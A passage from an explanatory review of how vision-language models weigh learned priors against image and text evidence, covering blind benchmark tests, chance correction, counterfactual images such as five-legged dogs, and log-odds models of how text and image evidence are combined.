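To test how well a model could answer from such patterns alone, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark,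 so it had probably not memorised the test.

This result is stronger evidence about ReXVQA than about the models that doctors might use. It shows that a model can score high on the benchmark without an X-ray, but the text-only model had been trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's own questions, which the radiologists had not studied. The result doesn't show that the multimodal models got their answers the same way.

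Other benchmarks depend much more on the image. Fu and colleagues tested eight openly available models on nine benchmarks. Without images, average accuracy fell from 73.5% to 1.6% on RefCOCO, which asks for a description of a marked region, and from 78.6% to 9.5% on CountBench, a counting test. On MMMU it fell only from 46.5% to 42.7%, and the three InternVL3.5 models did better without the images.

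### Allowing for lucky guesses

A mirage score gives the model credit for luck. Suppose a model gets 80% with images and 60% without, on questions with four options. The ratio is 75%, but random choice alone would get 25%. If a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy A is k + (1 − k)c, where c is the chance level. Solving for k gives (A − c)/(1 − c), which is 73% with images and 47% without. The share of knowledge that survives is the ratio of the two:

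(A_blind − c) / (A_image − c) = (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.25) ≈ 0.64

The correction matters most when there are few options. Asadi and colleagues used a version of VQA-RAD, one of their three medical benchmarks, that has only yes/no questions. A model that scored 80% with the scans and 50% without them, which is chance level, would have a mirage score of 63%. Guessing probably accounts for some of the apparent weakness of medical benchmarks. The correction lowers Gemini-3-Pro's mirage score from 47% to 25% on MicroVQA, which has five options, and from 49% to 31% on MedXpertQA-MM.

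The right chance level depends on what the tester wants to remove from the score. Setting it to one over the number of options removes only the effect of luck. Setting it to the score of a model that always gives the most common answer also removes any gain from answer frequencies, which are a kind of prior. A tester looking for priors should therefore correct only for luck, and report the score of the most common answer next to the result.

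### Telling the model that the image is gone

In these blind tests, Asadi and colleagues removed the images without telling the model, and the instructions still referred to an image. When benchmark builders look for questions that can be answered without an image, they often instead tell the model that it has no image and ask it to guess.

Removing the image silently and asking the model to guess without it give different scores. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 both ways on three benchmarks. For the guessing condition, they told the model in its instructions that the image had been removed and asked it to give its best guess from its knowledge, with a reason. Accuracy was lower than with silent removal on all three benchmarks. Silent removal gave the higher score in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects and guessing in 5, with 2 ties.

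Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two ways. When nothing tells it that the image is missing, it produces a description that suits the question, drawing on associations and hidden regularities in the benchmark. When it has to guess, it reasons more cautiously from what the question states. This is plausible, but the experiment covers only one model and one wording. Besides mentioning the missing image, the added sentences ask for a guess and a written reason, and either request could change the answers. Asadi and colleagues describe their account of the mechanism as inferential.

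Whatever the cause, a filter that asks the model to guess without the image will miss some questions that the model can answer from text. Those questions stay in the benchmark, where correct answers are credited to visual skill. Removing the image without telling the model is the better control because nothing else changes. The success of the trained text-only model suggests that even this control may underestimate how much can be answered from text alone.

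### Filtering out the questions

Asadi and colleagues used silent removal to develop a benchmark-cleaning procedure called B-Clean. The tester first runs every model in a comparison on the whole benchmark without images. The tester then deletes every question that at least one model answered correctly, and runs all the models on the remaining questions with images. An optional step trains a text-only model on the deleted questions and removes any others it can answer. With three models and without the optional step, B-Clean kept 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

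Lucky guesses explain much of this loss. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on about 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³), and B-Clean would delete all of those. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removes a question as answerable without the image only when a larger group of models has a mean blind score of at least two-thirds on it. Under that rule, a few lucky guesses aren't enough to remove a question, but a question that one model has memorised can stay in the benchmark.

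Cleaning also makes the remaining questions unusually hard. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, with images, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below the 20% expected from random choice. B-Clean keeps only questions that the model answered incorrectly without the image. If the model repeats its answer when the image is present, it is wrong again, so prior-driven answers can push its score below chance. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

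### What a blind answer leaves open

A model that can answer a question without the image may still have used the image when it had one. In the example with 80 correct answers with the photographs and 60 without, the model must have used the photographs on at least 20 questions, but it could have used them on all 80. The blind test therefore gives a minimum for how often a model used its images, but it can't show whether the model used the image on a particular question that it gets right both ways.

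A large drop in accuracy without the pictures also does not prove that a model's answers are evidence-driven. A model asked to count legs might recognise dogs, birds and insects and recall how many legs each usually has. It will do badly without the pictures because it cannot identify the animal, but its answers with them are still prior-driven.

### Removing part of the image

*Seeing without Looking* takes away only some of the evidence, deleting image tokens at random before they reach the language model. Its main test is POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. With 75% of the tokens deleted, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%. Two larger models did slightly better with 25% of the tokens deleted than with none deleted.

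The models may still have been using the image. Neighbouring tokens may carry the same information as the deleted ones, or a rough impression of the scene may be enough to answer the question. Language priors could also supply the answer. In addition, the encoder mixes information between patches before the deletion, so a surviving token may describe parts of the picture that the experimenters thought they had removed.

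Covering the photograph itself avoids that last problem. With three-quarters of each photograph blacked out, the seven models still scored between 76 and 81% on POPE, down from 94 to 98%. *Seeing without Looking* treats this as a small loss for such severe damage. The loss looks larger after correcting for chance, which is 50% here. Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 96% to 81%, losing a third of its accuracy above chance. In a separate condition, the same model fell to 60% at the higher of two noise levels. The paper calls this condition blur, but its supplement describes it as mixing in random noise.

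The experimenters also blacked out only the object in question. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" for 96% of the visible objects, for 90% when black covered the object's exact outline, and for 74% when it covered a rectangle around the object. The rectangle is the fairer test because a blacked-out outline still shows the object's shape, which is evidence of what the object is. The supplement reports that, on 149 questions whose answer was "yes", the average log-odds of "yes" over "no" fell from 4.6 for the original photographs to 2.2 with the outline covered and 1.1 with the rectangle covered. Much of the support for "yes" could therefore disappear without changing the answer.

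In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) took a similar measurement by blurring the region that the question was about. Zhang compared the model's next-word probabilities before and after the blur using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Across six models and three benchmarks, the divergence was below 0.05 for 40 to 97% of the questions. When Zhang blurred the whole image for one of the models, it was below 0.05 for only 6%.

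The threshold of 0.05 can miss large changes in the odds. If blurring lowers the probability of "yes" from 99% to 95%, the divergence is about 0.025, and Zhang's measure classes the question as insensitive. But the odds for "yes" have fallen from 99:1 to 19:1, so the blurred details had strengthened them about fivefold. For confident models, comparing log-odds better shows how much the region contributed. Blurring may also leave the evidence partly intact, since a blurred dog may still be recognisable as a dog.

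### Blank, noisy and swapped images

Some models require an image with every question, and an overseer may want to keep the input format the same. The usual substitutes are a blank image, random noise, a heavily blurred copy or a photograph from another question. Fu and colleagues averaged the scores from no image, a white image and a noise image into one baseline. Averaging them is reasonable if all three only remove information, but each also gives the model something new to respond to.

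A black image can count as evidence. *Seeing without Looking* used one for its "no image" condition, and accuracy on POPE fell to about 50%. In the supplement's version with "unknown" as an extra option, six of the seven models almost never answered "yes" to a black image, and five of them never chose "unknown". But "no" is the correct answer when the question is whether a black image contains a glove, so the 50% score doesn't show how well these models would do from the text alone, which is what a blind test is supposed to measure.

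When the experimenters mixed heavy noise into the images, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B chose "unknown" about 80% of the time, though neither ever did so for a fully black image. Natural photographs rarely look like either, so some of a model's reaction may come from the strangeness of the input. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compared blurred, all-zero and noise images as stand-ins for a missing picture and found that blurring disturbed the input least. However, blurring leaves colours and layout visible.

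A swapped image is a natural image, but the model can base an answer on it, and it may happen to show what the question asks about. Swapping also makes the responses harder to score. Ahmed and colleagues found that a judge given only the response counted an accurate description of the swapped image as a mirage, so they also gave their own judge a caption of the image the model had received. With this judge, they found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as though the image fitted the question for 74% of black images, 38% of swapped images of the same kind (such as one chest X-ray for another) and 24% of swapped images of a different kind.

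A model can also learn to pass one version of the test without improving on the others. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the same model on ordinary questions plus black images for which it should decline to answer, its mirage rate fell to zero on black images but was 92% on swapped images.

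## Pictures that contradict what the model knows

To test whether a model relies on the image or on what it already knows when the two disagree, researchers edit pictures so that the usual answer becomes wrong. The five-legged dog is one of these counterfactual images. This kind of test stays close to the definition of a prior-driven answer because it changes the relevant evidence, whereas removing the image shows only what the model can answer without it.

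### The paired design

Each test item has two pictures and one question. The first picture is ordinary, so the correct answer is the canonical one, meaning the one that is usually true of the thing shown. The second picture differs only in the part relevant to the question. For example, it might show the same dog in the same field with an extra leg.

The question should be neutral. "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't mention the dog or suggest a number. Vo and colleagues point out that earlier tests often included the usual answer in the question, for instance by asking whether the mouse is smaller than the cat when the picture shows a larger mouse. A wrong answer could then come from the wording as easily as from the model's knowledge.

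Testing the model on the ordinary picture as well shows whether it recognises the subject and understands the task. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark called PriVE-Bench. For its medical pairs, they took a brain scan and replaced the tumour region with the same region from a scan made with different MRI settings. The model had to judge whether the tumour region matched its surroundings. Gemma-3-12B judged 67% of the altered scans correctly but only 31% of the ordinary ones. It probably tended to report a mismatch whatever the scan showed, which the altered scans alone would not have revealed.

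### Why count the canonical errors

Suppose two models each get 40 of 100 five-legged dogs right. The first answers "four" for 55 of the remaining dogs and something else for 5. The second answers "three", "four" and "six" 20 times each. Their accuracy is the same, but the first model's errors pile up on the answer that its prior favours, while the second seems to count badly. The canonical-error rate, the share of wrong answers that equal the canonical one, separates them:

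canonical-error rate = canonical answers / (canonical answers + other wrong answers)

Canonical answers make up 55 of the first model's 60 errors (92%) and 20 of the second model's 60 (33%). Many papers instead report canonical answers as a share of all answers, which would be 55% and 20% here. That share falls whenever accuracy rises, so it is less useful for comparing the kinds of errors that two models make.

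The rate has to be compared with chance. With four options, a model that picks its wrong answers at random will choose the canonical one a third of the time. With a yes/no question about an altered picture, the only wrong answer is the canonical one, so the rate is 100% for every model and therefore uninformative.

In open-ended counting, adding a single leg to a dog makes an ordinary miscount look like a prior-driven answer. A model that overlooks one of the five legs will answer "four" even if it has no expectations about dogs. Removing a leg avoids this problem, because a model that overlooks one leg of a three-legged dog answers "two".

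### How often models give the usual answer

Vo and colleagues built VLMBias, a benchmark with seven domains: animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. Most of the image edits add or remove one element, such as a leg, a stripe on a shoe or a row of a Sudoku board. They tested five models available in 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On 66 unaltered images, all five identified every subject and gave every usual count or textbook answer correctly. On the benchmark's main questions, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, including 2% on animals and 26% on chess pieces.

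Canonical answers made up 75.70% of all answers and about 91% of errors. Both averages include the illusion figures, half of which were unaltered and so did not contradict the textbook answer. Without the illusion figures, mean accuracy falls to 11.4%, and canonical answers still make up about 90% of errors.

In a separate test, Vo and colleagues asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models answered correctly for all the ordinary images and 25% of the altered ones. Vo and colleagues conclude that the models cannot tell the two kinds of image apart. But in signal-detection terms, a 25% hit rate with no false alarms indicates some sensitivity and a very strict criterion, at least in some of the domains.

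CounterCount, a benchmark by Alzahrani and colleagues, has 554 pairs and a wider range of edits, including a giraffe with five heads and a gecko with one leg. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones. On the altered images, the models gave the canonical count in 39.1% of answers and another wrong count in 11.4%. The canonical count therefore made up 77% of errors (the canonical-error rate), compared with the 33% expected if models had chosen at random among the three wrong options. The models chose each of the other two wrong options in about 5.7% of answers. If miscounting led them to the canonical option equally often, it would explain about 6 of the 39 percentage points and leave 33 for the prior.

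Models gave the canonical count more often when parts were missing (64 to 67% of images) than when there were extra parts (22 to 36%), which supports this reading. A model that overlooked parts would undercount, which would move its answer away from the canonical count when parts are missing, but these models reported parts that were no longer there.

Majority votes among 25 people per image were correct for 98.9% of the ordinary CounterCount images and 97.5% of the altered ones, so the altered counts are visible. These scores probably overstate how well one person would do, because a majority of 25 would be right about 98% of the time even if each person were right only 70% of the time, independently of the others.

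Vo and colleagues measured individuals instead, showing 78 people pictures of animals for a fixed time. After 0.2 seconds, people counted the legs of altered animals correctly 50% of the time and gave the usual count 34% of the time. After two seconds, the figures were 94% and 5%. People also fall back on the usual answer when they have little time to gather evidence, as the Bayesian account predicts, but they rarely do so after two seconds.

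### What shifts the answers

Researchers have tried to reduce canonical answers by changing the picture, the instructions or the network's internal processing. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often models gave each type of answer to altered images. The last column is calculated from the other two, since the three changes must add up to zero.

| Change | Models | Correct | Canonical | Other |
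|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background removed (Vo and colleagues) | five models | +21.1 | −40.6 | +19.5 |
| Two labelled examples and a hint, animals only (Vo and colleagues) | o4-mini | +8.1 | −84.2 | +76.1 |
| The same examples and hint (Vo and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | +51.3 | −49.3 | −2.0 |
| Warning that counts may be unusual (Alzahrani and colleagues) | 16 models | +4.3 | −4.8 | +0.5 |
| All but the counted parts blurred (Alzahrani and colleagues) | 16 models | +4.3 | −4.8 | +0.5 |
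| Reasoning mode switched on (Alzahrani and colleagues) | four open models | +3.8 | −3.2 | −0.6 |
| Attention redirected to the counted parts (Alzahrani and colleagues) | 14 open models | +3.3 | −4.0 | +0.7 |
| Cropped view added (Sun and colleagues) | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 | +7.3 | −6.9 | −0.4 |
| Cropped view added (Sun and colleagues) | six open models | −3.6 | +2.6 | +1.0 |

The second row shows that fewer canonical answers need not mean more correct ones. When the experimenters told o4-mini that the animal had an unusual number of legs, it largely stopped giving the usual count, but most of its new answers were wrong too. GPT-4.1, given the same examples and hint, answered correctly much more often. An overseer who tracked only canonical answers would have rated o4-mini above GPT-4.1.

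Removing the background raised accuracy on VLMBias from 17% to 38%. Vo and colleagues infer that the background encourages the biased answer. But for animals, they cropped the picture to the part with the legs, which also hides much of what identifies the species and makes each leg larger. The gain could come from a weaker prior, clearer evidence or both. A rise in other wrong counts offset almost half of the drop in canonical answers, which means many of the models could not count the elements reliably even in the simplified pictures.

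In CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues separated these effects better by blurring everything except the counted parts, which stayed sharp and at their original size. The 4.3-point improvement is therefore more likely to come from making the subject harder to recognise. It is small, perhaps because a sharp leg or wing still suggests what the animal is.

Asking the model to look again does little. When Vo and colleagues followed each answer with a request to double-check it, mean accuracy rose by 2.7 points, to 19.75%. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only the picture added 1.9 points. In the log-odds account, a second look helps only if it adds new evidence, and rereading the same image tokens may add none. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini answered every question five times, the most common answer accounted for 93% of the responses. Their stated confidence averaged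 91%, so a user could not have spotted the errors from either consistency or confidence.

Warning the models in advance worked slightly better. Alzahrani and colleagues told them that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Accuracy rose to 53.8%, still far below the human score.

To redirect attention, the experimenters adjusted the models' attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the others. In each model, they selected the heads that already favoured the counted parts, multiplied those heads' weights on the relevant image tokens by two or three, and then rescaled the weights. In some settings they also blocked the rest of the image. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points although the models received no new information, which suggests that the models had been underusing some of the evidence they already had. The experimenters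 tried 12 settings per model and reported the best, so the gain is an upper limit for those settings. The method also requires someone to mark the relevant part of the picture first.

### Crops, boxes and zooms

Many recent systems can crop or enlarge an image before answering. When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini such tools, its accuracy on the largest version of the images rose only from 23% to 25%. The model used the tools on just 30% of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions was 52%, but they may have been easier, since the model itself chose when to use the tools.

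Sun and colleagues removed that choice in PriVE-Tools, an extension of their benchmark, by preparing the extra views themselves and giving them to every model. A view could be a crop of the edited region, a zoom panel showing the full image beside an enlarged detail, or a box drawn around the region. The question stayed the same, and no view had labels that gave away the answer.

Zoom panels raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8, both from about 47%. The six open models lost 3.0 points on average. Boxes raised the accuracy of the two closed models by 5.5 points and lowered that of the open models by 6.1, although the open models did not complete the box tests in two of the five domains. Crops helped most with everyday objects of an unusual colour or form, where they added 4.4 points across all eight models.

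All of these views lowered counting accuracy on average. The zoom panel lowered it least, by 3.1 points. Enlarging a bird's extra wing makes it easier to see, but the model still has to count the wings, and a crop may separate the wing from the others.

Showing the ordinary picture next to the altered one raised accuracy by 12.1 points on counting questions but lowered it by 17.4 points on questions about whether a part was present. Vo and colleagues tried a similar comparison with animals, asking whether both had the same number of legs. The models answered "no" for only 12% of the pairs, although "no" was always correct. A habit of answering "yes" would produce the same result. Including some pairs with equal numbers of legs would have tested for that habit.

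Sun and colleagues' prompts also reminded the models of the usual fact before asking about the picture. This reminder may have raised the canonical-error rates, about 96% for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, above what a neutral question would give. The comparisons between views are fairer because the prompt was the same with and without the crop.

### Naming the object

Editing a picture changes the evidence but not the prior. Xie and Alanwar instead varied the prior by asking about the same edited image in two ways. They recoloured objects in photographs, producing purple bananas and green stop signs, and drew a box around each. They then asked six open models what colour the boxed object was, once naming it, for example as "the banana", and once calling it only "the object".

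Naming the banana cannot make its purple skin harder to see. The pixels are identical, and in models that process the image before the question, so are the image tokens. Any difference between the answers must come from the wording. The word "banana" could still affect the answer in ways unrelated to colour, for instance by making it clearer which object the question is about. Xie and Alanwar therefore repeated the comparison with cars, cups and other things that have no usual colour. If P is the probability that the model reports the colour shown, the effect of the colour prior is

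(P_named − P_unnamed) for bananas and the like − (P_named − P_unnamed) for cups and the like

Suppose naming the object lowers P from 0.75 to 0.69 for bananas and raises it from 0.75 to 0.78 for cups. The changes are −0.06 and +0.03, so the word's link to a usual colour lowers P by 0.09. Without the cups, the experimenter would have estimated a drop of 0.06.

On clean images, naming an object that has a usual colour lowered the probability of reporting the colour in the image by 0.04 to 0.09. The effect was statistically distinguishable from zero in five of the six models. For objects without a usual colour, naming them had no effect or raised the probability by up to 0.09. The image still had more influence than the name, since the models reported the altered colour for 64 to 79% of the clean images.

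Xie and Alanwar also removed colour from the whole photograph in six steps while adding noise. If models rely more on priors when the evidence is weaker, that reliance should grow as the colour fades, and it did in five of the six models. On clean images, naming the object in the question reduced the probability of the visible colour by a relative 6 to 12%, compared with leaving it unnamed. By the fourth step, the reduction was 10 to 36%.

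They did not compare these shifts with those of an ideal observer. Their Bayesian prediction failed a check on objects without a usual colour, where the prior should not matter. It missed the observed probabilities by up to 0.32, several times the effect they were measuring.

The contrast measures only the part of the prior that the word adds. It misses any prior triggered by the banana in the picture, which affects both questions equally. This may explain why other naming experiments disagree. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" made almost no difference in CounterCount. When Vo and colleagues added specific names to their questions, the mean accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini fell from 18.4% to 13.7%, with most of the loss on chess pieces and none on animals. A name adds little if the picture already makes the animal obvious, so a small naming effect is weak evidence that a model has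 no prior.

### Results for newer models

VLMBias scores from early 2025 no longer describe current systems. Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which scored 30.7%. Its progress was uneven, with 85% on chess pieces and 5% on animals. CounterCount includes Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, and GPT-5.6 Luna, both with reasoning switched off. On the altered images, both scored lower than the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). The higher scores on CounterCount do not by themselves show progress since VLMBias, because the images and question formats differ.

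The effect of model size also differs between the two benchmarks. In VLMBias, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave canonical answers more often than the 7-billion version (68% vs. 53%). In CounterCount, larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family, except in Gemma-3. More knowledge may strengthen a model's priors while better training improves its use of the image. If so, the net effect of size would depend on the model family.

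In *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, Batra (2025) gave Gemini 3 Pro four altered figures he had drawn with simple code, and it got all four right. This is very limited evidence of improvement. One figure was a cartoon cat with six legs and the caption "Count carefully!", and another was a chessboard with five black circles. Neither is likely to strongly prompt the model to answer with the usual count.

None of these experiments tested Gemini 4, GPT-6 or the later Claude 5 models, so their results cannot be assumed to apply to those models. Anyone who relies on one of these models could measure its canonical-error rate directly, preferably with new pairs, since the developers may have trained on published ones.

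### Other causes of canonical errors

A model that sees poorly can make the same errors as one with a strong prior. If the image tokens don't encode an animal's fifth leg, "four" is a sensible guess. In VLMBias, accuracy was lower for altered car badges (0.4%) than for altered shoe logos (17.6%), probably in part because the badges take up so little of the picture. Testing the model on the unaltered picture doesn't rule out poor perception, since the model can answer correctly from memory.

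A better control is a task that is equally hard visually but has no usual answer. Vo and colleagues gave LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, pictures of four or five plain rectangles to count. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% when it had to tell four-legged from five-legged animals. Guessing would give 50% on both tasks. The lower score on animals is consistent with a prior, but the model was also poor at counting rectangles, so a prior cannot explain all of its errors on animals. A probe trained on the output of its image encoder told the two kinds of animal apart with 95% accuracy, so the visual information was available before the language model processed it.

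Vo and colleagues also tested Moondream-2B, a model with only 2 billion parameters that was trained to point at what it counts. It marked the position of each leg, and they counted the marks. The count was right for about 74% of the altered animals, compared with an average of 2% for the five large models. Because a small model could find the extra legs, poor picture quality is unlikely to explain the large models' errors, though this does not prove that the large models had encoded the extra legs.

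Faulty edits are another possible cause. An image generator may draw a leg that looks like a shadow, or fail to make the edit at all. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its badge, it often drew the usual four. If nobody checked such a picture, a model that correctly answered "four" would be marked as making a canonical error. People therefore have to inspect every altered image, and a separate group should answer the test questions to confirm that the change is visible.

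Human checks cannot show whether traces of editing disturb a network. Testing this requires a sham edit, which processes the picture in the same way but leaves the correct answer unchanged. Xie and Alanwar did this by recolouring some of their bananas and stop signs in their usual colours. A counting test could do the same by having the generator redraw one of a dog's four legs. If accuracy falls on sham edits too, some of the errors come from the editing. The flags and game boards in VLMBias are a partial substitute. Vo and colleagues drew them with code, so they have no generator artefacts, yet accuracy was only 9% on the flags and 2% on the boards. The boards are also difficult because they have many lines to count, with 19 in each direction on a Go board.

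The question can also be ambiguous. "How many legs does this parrot have?" could be about the bird in the picture or about parrots in general. Vo and colleagues asked whether shoes with four stripes carried Adidas logos and counted "yes" as wrong, though a person might reasonably call the design a badly copied Adidas logo. Asking for the number of visible stripes avoids that dispute. To test whether ambiguity explains the errors, an experimenter can tell the model to go by the picture alone and see how many errors disappear. This instruction removed few errors in VLMBias, and the warning in CounterCount helped only a little more. People scored 97.5% without that warning and 97.8% with it, so they evidently understood without it that the question was about the picture.

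## Measuring how much weight each source gets

Counting canonical answers shows how often a model follows its prior, but not how close it came to answering differently. The count also doesn't show whether the other source was weak or the model gave it too little weight. The same problem arises when a picture conflicts with accompanying text, such as a caption or a web page's code. Researchers have measured weights most closely in these picture-text conflicts, because they can improve or degrade either source in small steps.

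### Why counting wins is not enough

Most tests of such conflicts pair a clear picture with a clear text that supports a different answer, then count how often the model's answer matches each. *Beyond Modality Preference*, a 2026 paper on controlling which source a model follows, describes several such datasets, including MC², which has 2,000 items.

The best-known result comes from Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*. They tested ten models on photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote one accurate description and one that led to a wrong answer, and the prompt warned that the text might contain errors. Deng and colleagues kept the cases where a model gave one answer from the text alone and another from the image alone, and computed

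text preference ratio = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

The ratio was 83% for Claude Haiku and 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B when everyday photographs came with misleading descriptions. Deng and colleagues called this pattern "blind faith in text".

A high ratio has at least two explanations. The model may give text too much weight, or the text may be much stronger evidence than the picture, in which case an unbiased observer would follow it too. Claude Haiku's ratio was 83% on photographs, 48% on documents and 6% on web pages. A fixed bias towards text could produce that range only if the evidence also differed greatly.

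Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, therefore varied how hard each source was to use. They shrank or partly hid a coloured shape, and replaced plain statements of its colour with clues such as "the same as a morpho butterfly's wings". They then gave the model each source alone and measured the entropy H of its answer, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The relative uncertainty of the text (t) and the image (v) is

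ΔH = 2(H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v)

If the entropy is 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image, ΔH is −1. In all six models, the share of text answers fell steadily as ΔH rose. Zhang and colleagues defined a model's balance point as the ΔH at which it follows each source half the time. Qwen2-VL followed images more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but mainly because more of these particular images were easy for it. Qwen2.5-VL had the lower balance point, so it kept following the image even when the text was considerably easier.

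The balance point separates a model's leaning toward one source from the difficulty of the material. But a smooth curve doesn't show how the model combines its sources, because a model that always follows whichever source it is more confident in could produce much the same curve as one that adds the two together.

### From Bayes' rule to two weights

Barua and colleagues set out to distinguish these possibilities. In one of their examples, the question is what colour the sky is, the passage describes it as grey and the photograph shows it as blue. Let s be the log-odds of the text's answer, a_T, over the image's answer, a_V, when the model has both the passage t and the image v. As before, Bayes' rule in log-odds adds one term to the prior for each independent piece of evidence. If the passage and the image are independent once the answer is fixed, then

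s = e_T + e_V + π0

Here π0 is the prior log-odds given only the question. The evidence from the passage is e_T = log [P(t | a_T) / P(t | a_V)], and e_V is the same quantity for the image. Positive values favor the text's answer, so e_V is normally negative.

Nobody can directly observe the probability a model assigns to a photograph given that the sky is blue, but Bayes' rule also applies when only one source is present. The log-odds with the passage alone, s_T, must equal e_T + π0, so subtracting the prior, π0, leaves e_T. The same subtraction gives e_V from the log-odds with the image alone. Four prompts therefore supply every term in the equation: the question alone, with the passage, with the image, and with both.

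Suppose the log-odds for "grey" are 0.5 from the question alone, 4.5 with the passage and −1.5 with the image. Then e_T is 4 and e_V is −2, and an observer that adds the prior and both pieces of evidence at full weight gets 0.5 + 4 − 2 = 2.5. Adding 4.5 and −1.5 would give 3, because both numbers already include the prior and it would be counted twice.

A real model may not use each source at full strength when the other is present, so Barua and colleagues give each source a weight:

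s = π0 + β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V

A source with a weight of 1 moves the log-odds as much in combination as it does alone, and a source with a weight of 0.5 moves them half as much. The evidence terms vary by question, but the two weights are fixed for a given model and dataset. The model weights text more heavily than images when β_T/β_V is above 1.

The experimenters calculate the log-odds from the log-probability of each candidate answer, averaged over its tokens so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. Answer format can distort this measurement. Gemma 3 tends to begin an answer with "No" and gives almost no probability to "no", so the log-odds would partly have measured its preference for capital letters. Barua and colleagues therefore started its answers with "The answer is". In a check of 90 questions, this raised the median combined probability of the two candidates from about 3 in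 100 million to 0.6.

### Damaging both sources by degrees

The experiment used 2,765 questions about scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes. Barua and colleagues blurred each image at six levels, from none to 32 pixels, and replaced the passage's words with random ones at six levels, from 0 to 100%. Combining the two gives a 6 × 6 grid of conditions for every question. Each row and column of the grid gives a dose-response curve, which plots answers against graded changes in the evidence.

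All four models, which were small and openly available, moved towards the image's answer as the passage deteriorated and towards the text's answer as the image deteriorated. The change was gradual on photographs but faster on documents, where two pixels of blur switched Qwen3.5-4B's average preference from the image to the text, probably because the blur made small print illegible.

To test the equation, the experimenters estimated the two weights from the 11 conditions in which at most one source was damaged. They then used those weights to predict the log-odds for different questions in the 25 conditions in which both sources were damaged. The table shows R², the share of the variation in log-odds that each rule predicted, averaged over the three datasets.

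| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the surer source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add both at full weight | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Two fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Two weights and an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Two weights, a weight on the prior and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The interaction term added almost nothing to the fit, which supports treating the two sources as separate contributions. It would have improved the fit if a strong image changed how much the passage counted. A random forest, which can learn complicated rules, gained at most 0.015 over the two weights.

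Barua and colleagues conclude that the models blend their sources instead of choosing one. The table makes the case for blending look somewhat stronger than it is, because the two-weight model has two adjustable parameters and the rule of following the surer source has none. Adding both sources at full weight also requires no adjustable parameters, and it beats following the surer source by at most 0.11. On real-world scenes, it did slightly worse than following the surer source in three of the four models. A fairer comparison would give the rule of following the surer source an adjustable scale.

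Testing the weights on other kinds of damage gives better support for them. If the weights describe the model rather than its reaction to blur, they should also predict its answers when experimenters damage the sources differently. Barua and colleagues blacked out a growing share of each image's pixels and had a language model rewrite each passage in five steps of decreasing support. In one series, the passage first described the brand name on a pair of skis as clearly visible, then as faint, then as partial lettering, and finally left it out. The weights estimated from blur and random words predicted the new log-odds almost as well as freshly fitted weights did, with R² at most 0.021 lower. The ratio β_T/β_V changed by less than 10% in every case, including for three larger models of up to 12 billion parameters.

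However, the ratio varies with the task. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it was 1.06 on documents and 1.45 on photographs, so a weight measured on one kind of material may be wrong for another.

### Following the text while weighting the image more

Suppose that a model has no prior preference (π0 = 0), the passage supplies evidence of 4 and the image −2, and the weights are 0.6 for text and 1 for vision. Then

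s = 0 + 0.6 × 4 + 1 × (−2) = 0.4

which gives the text's answer a probability of 60%. The model follows the text although it weights vision more, because the passage supplies twice as much evidence. If blur halves the image's evidence to −1, s rises to 1.4 and the probability to 80%. If damage to the passage instead lowers its evidence to 3, s is −0.2 and the image's answer wins. The weights are the same in all three cases.

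Qwen3.5-4B behaved similarly. On real-world scenes, the passage provided average evidence of 4.8 with a weight of 0.48, and the image provided −1.7 with a weight of 0.71. The passage therefore contributed 2.3 and the image −1.2. On documents, where the images were more informative, the two contributions nearly cancelled out.

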